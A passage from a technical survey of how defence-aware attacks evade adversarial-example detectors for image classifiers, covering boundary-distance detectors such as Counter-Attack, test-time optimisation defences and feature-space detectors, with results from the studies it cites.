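The inner search is a sequence of calculations, so the attacker can sometimes compute how its result changes when x' changes. Suppose the outer search on the line starts at 0.65, where the inner search correctly returns 0.05. Moving x' to the right increases this distance, so the outer search moves right in steps of 0.1. The estimate is 0.15 at 0.75, then jumps to 2.15 at 0.85, where the input is past the peak.

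Getting a usable gradient through the inner search becomes harder as the search gets longer. By the chain rule, the effect of x' on the final point is the product of the effects of the individual steps. Over 20 steps, this effect shrinks to about a millionth if each step halves it, and grows more than 3,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.5. The attacker can't use the gradient in either case. If the search uses only the sign of the gradient, a tiny shift in x' usually shifts the whole path by the same amount, so the measured distance doesn't change and its gradient is zero.

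Still, the direct method sometimes works. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input before classifying it. One defence repeatedly cleans the image with a generative network, and its designers had tested it using an approximate gradient of that procedure. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the procedure exactly and averaged over its random noise. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

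#### Replacing the parts that have no gradient

If part of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker still runs the real defence forwards to get its output, and uses the substitute only to work out how to change the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. For a step that returns roughly what it receives, such as light noise removal, the substitute can be "output equals input".

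One of the defences it broke this way was PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers had dismissed attacks on the whole system, partly because gradients would vanish in the long replacement procedure. The approximation avoided computing gradients through that procedure, and accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% the designers had claimed.

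Croce and colleagues attacked a defence that runs projected gradient descent on its input to make the image look more consistent to the network. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images the defence produces, so that each step of the attack pushed all of those images towards the wrong label. The defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

Of the nine defences, the one most similar to Counter-Attack is by Wu and colleagues. It runs a 20-step attack on each input and then classifies the result. Croce and colleagues built adversarial examples against a copy with only five inner steps, then tested them on the full version. Examples built against the classifier alone, without the defence, left the defended classifier with 65.9% robust accuracy. Those built against the five-step copy reduced this to 61.1%, slightly below the undefended classifier's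 63.0%. So an attacker may not need to model the detector's full search, since a shorter one can be similar enough.

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) offers some evidence on the other side. It proposes a defence that also attacks each input before classifying it, and reports that gradient approximation broke the defence only if this inner attack had few steps. It also considers reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among inputs that the inner attack leaves unchanged, and describes the necessary formula as extremely hard to derive. These results come from the defence's designers, whose attacks may not have been the best available. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own tests.

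The defences in this group change the image or the network and then classify, and none of them reports a distance. The results show that attackers can optimise against an inner search, but they don't measure how far attackers can shift a distance estimate.

#### Averaging over randomness

If the detector starts its search from random points, the same input gives different results on different runs, and a gradient from one run may mislead the attacker. The usual remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over many runs:

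∇E[F(x')] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇Fᵢ(x')

where F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and Fᵢ is its value on the i-th of n runs. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on ME-Net, a defence that hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them. Gradient approximation alone left one version with 35% accuracy, while averaging over 40 random draws as well reduced it to 15%.

The attacker should average the smallest distance from each run of the detector over many runs, rather than average the distances from individual searches. Suppose each run starts ten searches at random points on the line and keeps the smallest distance. If nine searches return 2.1 and one returns 0.3, the average is 1.92, which looks like a success for the attacker, but the detector keeps the 0.3 and flags the input.

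Designers of more recent defences sometimes use these methods in their own tests. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a correction step for the image-and-text model CLIP. It includes an attack that optimises against both the rule that triggers the correction and the whole system's output, averaging over the system's random image transformations.

#### Searching by queries

An attacker can also work without gradients, by trying changes to the input and keeping those that help. One of the nine defences alters each image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer, which hinders attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced robust accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues used a search of this kind against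 Hu and colleagues' detector, which contains an attack loop.

With white-box access, the attacker can run a private copy of Counter-Attack and needn't send any suspicious queries to the real one. But this takes a lot of computation, because a thousand outer steps, each with an inner search of a thousand passes, require about a million passes through the network, not counting restarts or averaging.

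### What a pool of searches adds

If the detector runs several searches and keeps the smallest distance, the attacker has to find a single input that makes every search fail, because one successful search is enough for the defender. In the example on the line, the leftward search protects the detector even though the rightward search is wrong by a factor of seven.

This protection depends on the searches failing on different inputs. DeepFool, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method would all follow the same slope to the right from 0.9, so using all three would be no better than using one. Running any of them for longer wouldn't help either. A search that starts from random points or uses no gradient is more useful.

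Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, studied how to divide a fixed number of passes among different attacks. They found that some attacks stopped contributing after 100 or 200 of the 1,000 passes allowed, and that the remaining passes were better used on other attacks. For L2 changes, their pools of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended models, using 4,000 passes per image where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Such reductions matter a good deal for a detector that must search every input it receives.

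But the best result from a pool is only an upper limit on the distance. Scionis and colleagues compare each set of attacks with the best result from their full collection, so they would not notice an input for which every attack overestimates the distance. They also started the attacks from ordinary images, not from inputs chosen to cause such overestimates. An attacker who knows the pool can work on raising its smallest estimate, switching whenever a different estimate becomes the smallest. This should be harder against a more varied pool, but nobody has shown that the attacker must run out of inputs.

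### Why a small average error is not enough

In UG100, the heuristic pools overestimated the distance by only 2–5% on average, but a low average can include very large individual errors. Suppose a search is exact on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and returns seven times the true distance on the last one, as at 0.9 on the line. The mean overestimate is only 0.06% (600% divided by 10,000), but an attacker would use the one bad input.

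Testing more inputs narrows the gap only slowly. Finding no gross error in 2,300 randomly chosen images gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.13% of images drawn in the same way have one. But the attacker has a method for finding errors and doesn't need to draw images at random. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can take at least 26 brightness levels, which gives more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ candidates around a single original. Even if only one candidate in a trillion had a gross error, there would still be an enormous number to find.

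The defender measures the average of h(x) − d(x) over typical inputs, but the attacker looks for the maximum of h(x') − d(x') among the inputs within reach that get a wrong answer. A low average does not limit the maximum unless something else is known about the search, such as that its result is guaranteed to be within a known factor of the true distance. A buffer fitted to typical errors has the same weakness, and Marro and Lombardi caution that their accuracy figures may not hold for other distributions of inputs.

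None of this proves that inputs with large errors exist near most originals. On a particular network, a varied pool might be accurate everywhere within the radius. No one appears to have published a test of a defence-aware attack on Counter-Attack itself.

Such a test would be easier to run than the UG100 comparison, because it wouldn't need the exact solver that restricted Marro and Lombardi to tiny networks. Suppose an attacker finds an x' within ε of x that gets a different answer from x, and the detector accepts x'. The true distance for x' is then at most ε, because x is that close and gets a different answer, so the detector's estimate was too high. A researcher could therefore count the successful attacks on a network of any size that the heuristics can handle.

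## What happened when detectors based on boundary distance were attacked?

Counter-Attack flags inputs close to the decision boundary because such inputs are, by definition, not locally robust, regardless of who produced them or how. Other detectors treat distance from the boundary as evidence that an input is adversarial, because their designers observed that adversarial examples tended to lie unusually close to the boundary or unusually far from it.

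The two kinds of detector can run almost identical code, but they fail for different reasons. To evade Counter-Attack, an attacker who stays within ε has to make its search fail. The other kind looks for a symptom that only particular attacks produce, so an informed attacker can avoid producing it. The failures described below come from tests that date from 2019 to 2022 and used the image classifiers of that time, so they don't show how newer designs would fare.

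### Attacking an image twice

If someone runs the Carlini-Wagner search again from its own result, just across the boundary, a tiny change is enough to flip the answer back, whereas an unaltered image usually needs a larger one. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, turned this into a detector that attacks each incoming image and flags it if the change is smaller than a threshold. They credit the basic idea to Worzyk and Kramer, who tried it in 2018, and added a proof for the L2 version of the attack on ReLU networks. In outline:

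1. With a suitable penalty and shrinking step sizes, a successful attack converges to some point x* on the decision boundary.
2. If the attacker stops within a small distance r of x*, the second attack never strays more than 3r from x*. The change it finds therefore measures at most 4r.
3. The longer the attacker runs the search, the smaller r becomes, so the second change shrinks towards zero. The distances of unaltered images don't shrink, so in the limit a threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

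The more carefully the attacker minimises the change, the easier the result is to detect.

In practice the separation was good but imperfect. Rottmann and colleagues measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a smaller second change than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would score 50%. When both attacks used the L2 norm, the detector scored 99.13% on 5,000 attacked and 5,000 unaltered images from CIFAR10. It scored 96.04% on 500 of each from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The highest figure in the paper, 99.73%, is for two attacks that used different norms.

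At one threshold on CIFAR10, the L2 detector flagged 4,817 of the 5,000 attacked images (96.3%) and 208 of the 5,000 unaltered ones (4.2%). The paper's text mentions only 16 false positives, which doesn't match its table. With L∞ for both attacks, the detector flagged 98.4% of attacked images but also 16.3% of unaltered ones.

The second attack also usually restored the image's original label. On CIFAR10 it did so for 99.94% of the images attacked under L2, but for 73.32% when the first attack had aimed for a particular wrong label, presumably because the nearest other label was then less often the original one.

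### Which attacker this fits

The proof by Rottmann and colleagues applies to a Carlini-Wagner attacker who sets the margin κ to zero, wants the smallest possible change and doesn't know about the detector. They left larger margins to later work, though they expected some of the effect to survive. The proof also doesn't cover projected gradient descent, which need not stop at the boundary. They did not test a defence-aware attacker, and they explicitly don't claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

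The linear rule 3a + 4b − 5 shows how small a change can evade the detector. The original input (0.9, 1.2) is 0.5 from the boundary. An attacker who minimises the change moves it by, say, 0.51, and the second attack flips the answer back with a change of 0.01. A detector with a threshold of 0.2 flags this input, but an attacker who knows the threshold can move the original by a little over 0.7 and pass. Moving it by 1.0 gives (0.3, 0.4), which is as far from the boundary as the original, so no distance threshold can tell the two apart.

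Counter-Attack with a radius of 1 would flag all of these adversarial inputs, since even the last is only 0.5 from the boundary. It would also flag the unaltered original, which is a false alarm only if the aim is to detect tampering. By the symmetry argument, a symptom detector that used an exact search and a threshold of ε would have the same guarantee. The weakness comes from choosing the threshold to separate unaltered images from those produced by one attack.

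### A detector that expects images to be close to the boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) made nearly the opposite assumption in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, which describes the detector with an attack loop mentioned earlier under Hu's name. They started from theoretical work suggesting that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, natural images lie close to the boundary of every other class. Yet random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, so the regions with a different label must be near but sparse. They proposed that an unaltered image has both properties and that an adversarial one usually lacks at least one.

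The detector has a test for each property:

- The noise test adds random Gaussian noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. A large change counts as suspicious.
- The step test runs projected gradient descent on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. Here a large number of steps is suspicious. The detector runs the test once towards a randomly chosen label and once towards any other label.

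An image has to pass every test. The detector includes the step test because the noise test alone had failed in earlier work. An attacker can beat the noise test by pushing the image deep into the region of the wrong label, where noise no longer has much effect. Yu and colleagues ran an attack aimed at the noise test on 1,000 ImageNet images. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images began to look as stable as real ones, but the number of steps needed to change their label started to climb at almost the same point. They concluded that an attacker has to trade one test off against the other.

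One design flags an image as attacked when it lies too close to the boundary, and the other when it lies too far away. Both criteria fit some attacks, because an adversarial example's distance from the boundary depends largely on what the attacker chose to optimise. A search that minimises the change to the image ends close to the boundary, while one that maximises confidence ends deep inside the wrong region.

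### The designers' own defence-aware test

Yu and colleagues did test their detector against an attacker who knew all about it. They had the attacker minimise a sum of four terms,

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

where L₁ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and L₂ is small when noise leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other two deal with the step test. L₃ is small when a single gradient step towards another label nearly gets there, and L₄ when a single step away from the current label is enough to leave it. The number of steps is a whole number and has no gradient, so these one-step versions served as substitutes. The weight λ was 2 for ImageNet and 3 for CIFAR-10, values that Yu and colleagues chose so that L₁ would dominate and nearly every attack would at least fool the classifier.

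The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 in L∞, a generous limit that often left visible distortion. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of the adversarial images from each of six versions of the attack at a false positive rate of 20%, and at least 26.4% at a rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rates were 37.4% and 18.7%, respectively.

Even in the designers' own test, the detector caught only 49% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%, where flagging images at random would have caught 20%. But Feature Squeezing, an older detector that Yu and colleagues attacked in a similar way, caught almost nothing on ImageNet, so 49% looked like real progress.

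The results for each test seemed to confirm the trade-off. When the attacker used projected gradient descent with a low learning rate (0.01), the noise test alone caught 58.5% of the ImageNet examples and the step test towards a chosen label caught 20.5%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%. When the attacker did well on one test, the other accounted for most of the detections. Yu and colleagues described the two criteria as mutually exclusive for an attacker, but did not call the method impervious.

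### The attack that passed both tests

The detector withstands attack only if no misclassified image within the radius is both stable under noise and close enough to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues searched for such an image directly. They dropped the four-part loss and split the search into two simple stages.

First they ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, ignoring the detector, to get a confidently misclassified image x'. Such an image passes the noise test but lies too deep to pass the step test. Then they moved it back towards the original x in a straight line:

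x_α = αx' + (1 − α)x

Setting α = 1 gives the confident adversarial example, and α = 0 gives the original. The attackers hoped that an intermediate value would give a point far enough past the boundary to withstand noise but close enough to pass the step test.

Their first version tried 1,000 values of α and ran the real detector on each. It took several minutes per image, because every check involves running the detector's own attack. It also sometimes missed solutions that a finer search would have found, so they switched to a binary search. If the midpoint passes the noise test but fails the step test, it is too deep, and the search moves towards the original. If it fails the noise test but passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary, and the search backs away. If it fails both, the attacker generates a new x' and starts again. (The paper prints the two updates the wrong way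 round: moving towards the original requires a smaller α, but the printed rule raises it.)

Suppose the boundary lies at α = 0.2, the noise test passes from 0.28 upwards, and the step test passes up to 0.35. The search tries 0.5 (too deep), 0.25 (too close to the boundary), 0.375 (too deep) and then 0.3125, which passes both tests, so it needs four runs of the detector. The attacker also has to check that the label is still wrong, since most unaltered images pass both tests too.

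The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset. Tramèr and colleagues kept to the threat model that Yu and colleagues had set. The results showed that, for practically every image, there was a point that met both of the criteria that were supposed to be mutually exclusive.

This doesn't carry over directly to Counter-Attack. The attack left the step count accurate and found images whose count the detector classified as normal, whereas Counter-Attack would flag a moderately close image for being close. But the method is still relevant. Tramèr and colleagues never differentiated through the detector's inner search. They varied a single number and checked the detector's verdict, so the attack loop inside the detector slowed them down but didn't stop them. The same approach would work on the one-dimensional example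 from the previous section.

### Why the original evaluation missed it

Tramèr and colleagues mainly blame the loss. It had four terms, with no separate weights on the last three, and even two terms are often hard to balance. They suspected that L₁ would dominate the others, producing much the same images as an attack that ignored the detector. The terms for the step test also relied on an approximate gradient, a technique that they warn works only on functions that are already nearly differentiable.

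Yu and colleagues plotted the four terms during the attack and saw L₃ stay high while L₂ came back down. They read this as a conflict between the two tests. The later result suggests instead that gradient descent couldn't minimise all the terms of the sum at once. An optimiser's failure to satisfy two conditions together is weak evidence that no input satisfies both, especially if nobody has tried a different optimiser.

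The second problem was in the code. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, at the same radius, projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, though the two usually perform within a few percentage points of each other. They read the implementation and found that it used the raw gradient, whereas the usual L∞ version uses only the gradient's sign. The raw gradient of the first loss can be as large as 1 when the classifier is undecided but 10⁻⁵ or smaller when it is confident, so an attack that moves in proportion to the gradient barely moves from an input the classifier is confident about.

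The detector's step test used the same code, so its step count, which was meant to stand in for distance from the boundary, also depended on how confident the classifier was. If the boundary is 0.1 away and the step size is 0.01, using the sign of the gradient moves each pixel 0.01 per step and takes about 10 steps. Using the raw gradient also takes about 10 steps if the gradient is 1, but about a million if it stays at 10⁻⁵. This fits Yu and colleagues' own report that the step test towards any other label was useless on CIFAR-10, because the classifier was so confident about clean images that changing their label took too many steps.

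Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that leaving out the sign was deliberate. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been more effective with the sign, but didn't test this, so it remains unclear how much of the failure was due to the idea and how much to a poor measure of distance.

### Defences that run an optimisation on every input

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, some of which came up in the previous section. These defences don't estimate a distance, but the results show whether searching at test time has made them more robust. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L∞ changes of up to 8/255, or up to 2/255 for the activation-correcting defence. The last column is for the same network with the defence switched off.

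| What the defence does | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Attacks the input, then classifies the result | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
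| Makes altered copies of the image get consistent answers | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards what a second network rates as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Takes several steps towards what a second network rates as clean | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores image structure learned from comparing images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with a generative network | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

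All nine defences were weaker than reported. The 34.5% for the activation-correcting defence comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of its designers' test, for which the designers had claimed 50%. Five of the defences were applied to networks that training had already made robust. One of these five made no difference, and the other four lowered accuracy. The remaining four defences each helped a network that was weak without them. The largest gain was 33.7 percentage points, from the generative network, but the classifier was still well below the best ordinary robust models of the time.

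Croce and colleagues could explain without an experiment why the defence that raises confidence brought no gain. Making a classifier surer of the answer it already gives doesn't move the decision boundary, so every input that fooled the original network still fools the defended one. This argument doesn't apply to Counter-Attack, which also leaves the boundary where it is but can refuse an input.

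Several of the original evaluations also had an avoidable flaw. Their designers used AutoAttack to build adversarial examples against the undefended network, then tested the defended network on them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to find an adversarial example. It failed often because the undefended networks were already robust, so the designers were mostly testing their defences on unaltered images. For the differential-equation layer, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy on examples transferred this way, and 52.2% when they also kept the altered images from failed attempts.

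Most of these defences added a lot of computation. The slowest took 518 times as long as the plain network, because it tries eleven radii for each image and runs five steps of gradient descent at each. Yu and colleagues' detector took about five seconds per unaltered image on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Most of that time was spent on the step test, which needs a high limit on the number of steps to keep false positives down. On ImageNet, the version of the test that accepts any other label took an average of 4.5 seconds for an unaltered image and less than a quarter of a second for an adversarial one.

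## Are detectors that measure distance in feature space harder to evade?

A detector that searches for the decision boundary has to run an attack on every input. Another family of detectors avoids this by measuring distance inside the network. Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called its features, and the features from the last layers determine the label. The defender records the features of ordinary images in advance, and the detector flags any new input whose features lie too far from them. Checking an input usually takes a single pass through the network and a comparison.

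In published tests, detectors that measure distance in feature space have been no harder to evade, and in one respect the attacker's task is easier. The attacker only needs an input that gets the wrong label and whose features really are close to those of ordinary images, whereas evading Counter-Attack requires making a search fail. The symmetry argument that protects exact Counter-Attack doesn't rule out such an input, because a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way.

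### Four ways to compare features

Euclidean distance treats all features alike, although some vary much more than others among ordinary images. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Write φ(x) for the features of x in a chosen layer, μ_c for the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is

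d(x) = min_c √( (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) )

where the minimum picks out the nearest class. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a class average of (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 from the average in Euclidean distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4, so the second point is much more suspicious.

This formula treats the features of each class as following a single bell-shaped distribution. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) doubt that this suits the middle layers of a network, where the features are very numerous, often can't be negative, and may form several clusters per class.

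Other detectors make weaker assumptions. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of many ordinary images, finds the k closest to the new input, and checks their labels. If the classifier labels the input "ostrich" but most of the neighbours are pandas, the input is suspect. A density detector estimates the density of features around the input and flags the input if that density is low.

A local-dimension detector measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance quadruples the number of stored points within it, the local dimension is 2, and if the number grows eightfold, the dimension is 3. Ma and colleagues proposed this detector in 2018 because adversarial examples tended to have unusually high local dimensions.

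### Adding the distance to the attacker's loss

The features are a differentiable function of the pixels, and the Mahalanobis distance is a differentiable function of the features. A single backward pass through the network therefore shows how each pixel affects the distance. The attacker has no inner search to differentiate through, and can simply minimise

L(x') + λ · d(x')

while keeping x' within the radius. L is small when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and λ is a weight that sets how much the distance counts.

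Suppose the attacker can reach only three images and the detector flags any image whose distance exceeds 5. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target label.

- Image A has a loss of 0.01 (a probability of 99%) and a distance of 12.
- Image B has a loss of 0.05 (95%) and a distance of 3.
- Image C has a loss of 2.3 (10%) and a distance of 1.

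With λ = 0, the attacker picks A, which fools the classifier but not the detector. With λ = 2, the totals for A, B and C are 24.01, 6.05 and 4.3, so the attacker picks C, which passes the detector but probably doesn't get the wanted label. With any λ between about 0.005 and 1.1, the attacker picks B, which fools both.

The two goals are often compatible. An image whose features are typical of ostriches will usually get the label "ostrich", so moving the features towards the ostrich average helps with both. The main obstacle is the radius, which limits how far the attacker can move them. Too large a weight on the penalty can also make the attack fail if the detector measures the distance to the nearest class. The penalty may then pull the features back to the original class, where the distance is small but the label is correct.

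### Mahalanobis distance against a penalty

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) varied this weight in tests on a ResNet-18, a common image network, that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In its unusual threat model, the attacker changes an image so much that a person can no longer recognise it, but wants the classifier to keep the original, correct label. These images are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the change has a minimum size instead of a maximum.

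In the main test of evasion, the changes had an L2 size of about 12, the same as shifting every colour value by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a pilot, five people recognised only 9% of the images changed by roughly this much.

Borji set the detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of unaltered images. When the attacker ignored the detector, it flagged every altered image. It also caught 98% of conventional adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent, while a detector based on the classifier's confidence caught none of either kind. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's loss:

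| Weight λ | Label kept | Flagged by the targeted detector | Flagged by a detector fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty weight of 0.001 was enough to evade the detector completely, and the attacker could raise it to 0.02 with almost no harm to the attack's other goals. Above that, the penalty began to outweigh those goals. At a weight of 1, the classifier kept the label about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

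The last column shows that the attack also evaded a detector that Borji had fitted on separate images. Borji concludes that the attacker needs to know only the type of detector, not its parameters. If so, keeping the parameters secret would be of little use. However, the attacker still had full access to the network that produced the features. It is also unsurprising that the attack carried over, because two large samples of ordinary images from the same dataset should have similar averages and covariances.

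Moving the detector to another layer helped only slightly. When the attacker penalised the distance in the network's second-to-last layer, a detector at an earlier layer still caught 22% of the images. Penalising the distance in both layers reduced this to zero.

One variant, which uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, caught none of the evasive images when its threshold was set properly. It first appeared to withstand the attack because it flagged 100% of the images whatever the weight, but its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, it also flagged 77% of new, unaltered images.

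The detector was weaker with a small vision transformer, flagging 43% of the images even when the attacker ignored it. A weight of 0.001 cut this to 1% or less without making the attack less successful. The range of useful weights was narrower than for the ResNet, though. At 0.02, the transformer kept the label on 66% of the images, compared with 99% for the ResNet.

Borji describes the weakness as a general property of feature-distance detection, but tested the penalty only on CIFAR-10 and only with this unusual attacker. The original image's features are already typical of the right class, so the attacker has to keep them typical while changing the pixels as much as necessary. A conventional attacker has to make the features typical of another class with a small change to the pixels, which may be harder. Borji didn't test whether a penalty would also hide the conventional adversarial examples,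 98% of which the detector had caught.

### Getting a gradient out of neighbour counts

Raghuram and colleagues did test a conventional attacker, using a nearest-neighbour detector of their own called JTLA. At each layer, JTLA counts the labels among the k nearest stored images and compares the counts with those it would expect for the label that the classifier has given. The measure of disagreement is

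T = Σ kᵢ · log( kᵢ / (k · πᵢ) )

where kᵢ is the number of neighbours in class i and πᵢ is the expected share. Suppose 9 of the 10 nearest neighbours of an "ostrich" image are usually ostriches and one is a panda. An image with exactly those neighbours scores 0. An image labelled "ostrich" with 4 ostriches and 6 pandas around it scores 4·log(4/9) + 6·log(6/1), or about 7.5. JTLA combines these scores across layers. It gives the highest final scores to images that look unusual for the label they received but normal for some other label.

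A neighbour count has no useful gradient, because a stored image either is among the nearest k or isn't. Raghuram and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth one, in which a stored image at distance d contributes exp(−d²/σ²). Suppose only images within a distance of 1 count as neighbours, and σ is 1. If a stored image moves from 1.1 away to 1.05, the ordinary count stays at zero, but the smooth count rises from 0.30 to 0.33, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. The attack minimises

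‖δ‖² + λ · log S_c − λ · log S_t

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change, and S_c and S_t are the smooth counts for the original class and the target class, added up over all layers. Here a small λ favours small changes. Raghuram and colleagues used a ten-step search to find the smallest λ that worked for each image. The attack is grey-box: the attacker knows the whole network but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses.

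They compared JTLA with five other detectors against this attack and three standard ones. JTLA had the best average precision in nearly every comparison on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks adversarial inputs above ordinary ones. Against the new attack on SVHN, however, a detector called "the odds are odd" did better.

The results on MNIST are less reassuring. The attack targeted one version of JTLA, and that version's performance at low false positive rates fell sharply as the changes to the images grew larger. A version that combined the layers differently did better than all the other detectors, possibly because the attacker hadn't optimised against it.

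The test was also lenient on the detector, because Raghuram and colleagues counted an attack as successful once it changed the label predicted by the defence, whether or not the detector would flag the image. They also chose the smallest λ that achieved this, so the attack could stop while the detector would still flag the image. An attacker who wanted to get past JTLA would include its final score in the attack's objective.

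### Matching the features of a whole set of images

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs no tailoring to a particular detector. It works on 250 images at once and tries to make their features follow the same distribution as those of ordinary images. If it succeeds, a detector that relies on any statistical difference between the two groups should have trouble telling them apart.

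The attack measures the difference between two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form this is

average k(a, a') + average k(n, n') − 2 · average k(a, n)

where a and a' are adversarial examples, n and n' are ordinary images, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two images' features move apart. If images are as similar across the two sets as they are within each set, the result is zero. The attacker adds up this difference over the network's layers, multiplies the total by a weight γ, and adds the usual loss for getting the wrong label.

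Kaya and colleagues first tested the attack on detectors that examine a set of inputs together, which gives the defender far more evidence than one image does. The most recent of these, SAMMD, needed only 30 examples made with projected gradient descent to detect the attack every time. Against the new attack on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 0.03, the weight had the expected effect:

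- At γ = 1, every image got the wrong label, and SAMMD detected 20% of the sets.
- At γ = 32, 97% of the images got the wrong label, and SAMMD detected 6% of the sets.
- At γ = 128, only 58% of the images got the wrong label, and SAMMD detected 0.3% of the sets.

In each case, SAMMD had 300 examples for testing and another 300 for tuning. At the middle setting, its detection rate was close to its false positive rate of up to 5%. It needed 2,000 adversarial examples, half for tuning and half for testing, to get back to 78% detection. Kaya and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have so many. These detectors also assume that a set is either entirely adversarial or entirely ordinary, which would be false if an attacker mixed a few adversarial examples into normal traffic.

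The attack had to cover all the layers. When Kaya and colleagues targeted only the fifth layer, a detector there caught 3% of the sets, but one at the fourteenth layer caught all of them. When they targeted every layer, no detector at any layer caught more than 3% with 100 examples. An older method, which copies the features of a particular ordinary image, worked much less well because two images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another.

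They then tried the same images on four detectors that judge one input at a time. The table gives the share of ordinary images each detector has to flag to catch 95% of the adversarial examples. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

| Detector | Against projected gradient descent | Against the distribution-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | 40% | 95% |
| Mixture of bell curves for each class | 34% | 92% |
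| The odds are odd | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

The density detector did no better than chance against the defence-aware attack. JTLA's result is harder to interpret because JTLA already did badly against ordinary projected gradient descent. It did well against another standard attack, so Kaya and colleagues call its results inconsistent.

An attacker who lacks the exact network, or who faces an adversarially trained one, still has a real chance of being caught. When Kaya and colleagues built the examples on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, only 46% got the intended wrong label, and the best layer's detector caught 84% of the sets of 100 examples. On an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on 42% of the images, and SAMMD detected 37% of the sets of 300 examples. Raising the radius to 0.07 increased the attack's success to 82% but also raised detection to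 46%.

### The earlier record

Attackers had been evading statistical detectors for years before these tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, published in 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Three trained a network to recognise adversarial examples, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two used other statistical tests, including a density estimate, and two blurred the input or added randomness. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

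An attacker who targeted the ten detectors evaded all of them, but three gave a little extra robustness and two helped only on simple datasets. The other five gave none. The detector by Grosse and colleagues retrains the classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the attack still succeeded every time but needed changes 10% larger on average. If the size of the changes is capped, that increase protects only images that already needed changes close to the cap. On CIFAR-10, no detector forced the attacker to make changes that a person could see.

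Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was. For a detector that used a separate network, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra "adversarial" label, then ran their usual attack on it. If this function gave an image the target label, the image had fooled both networks, so they didn't need a separate weight for the detector.

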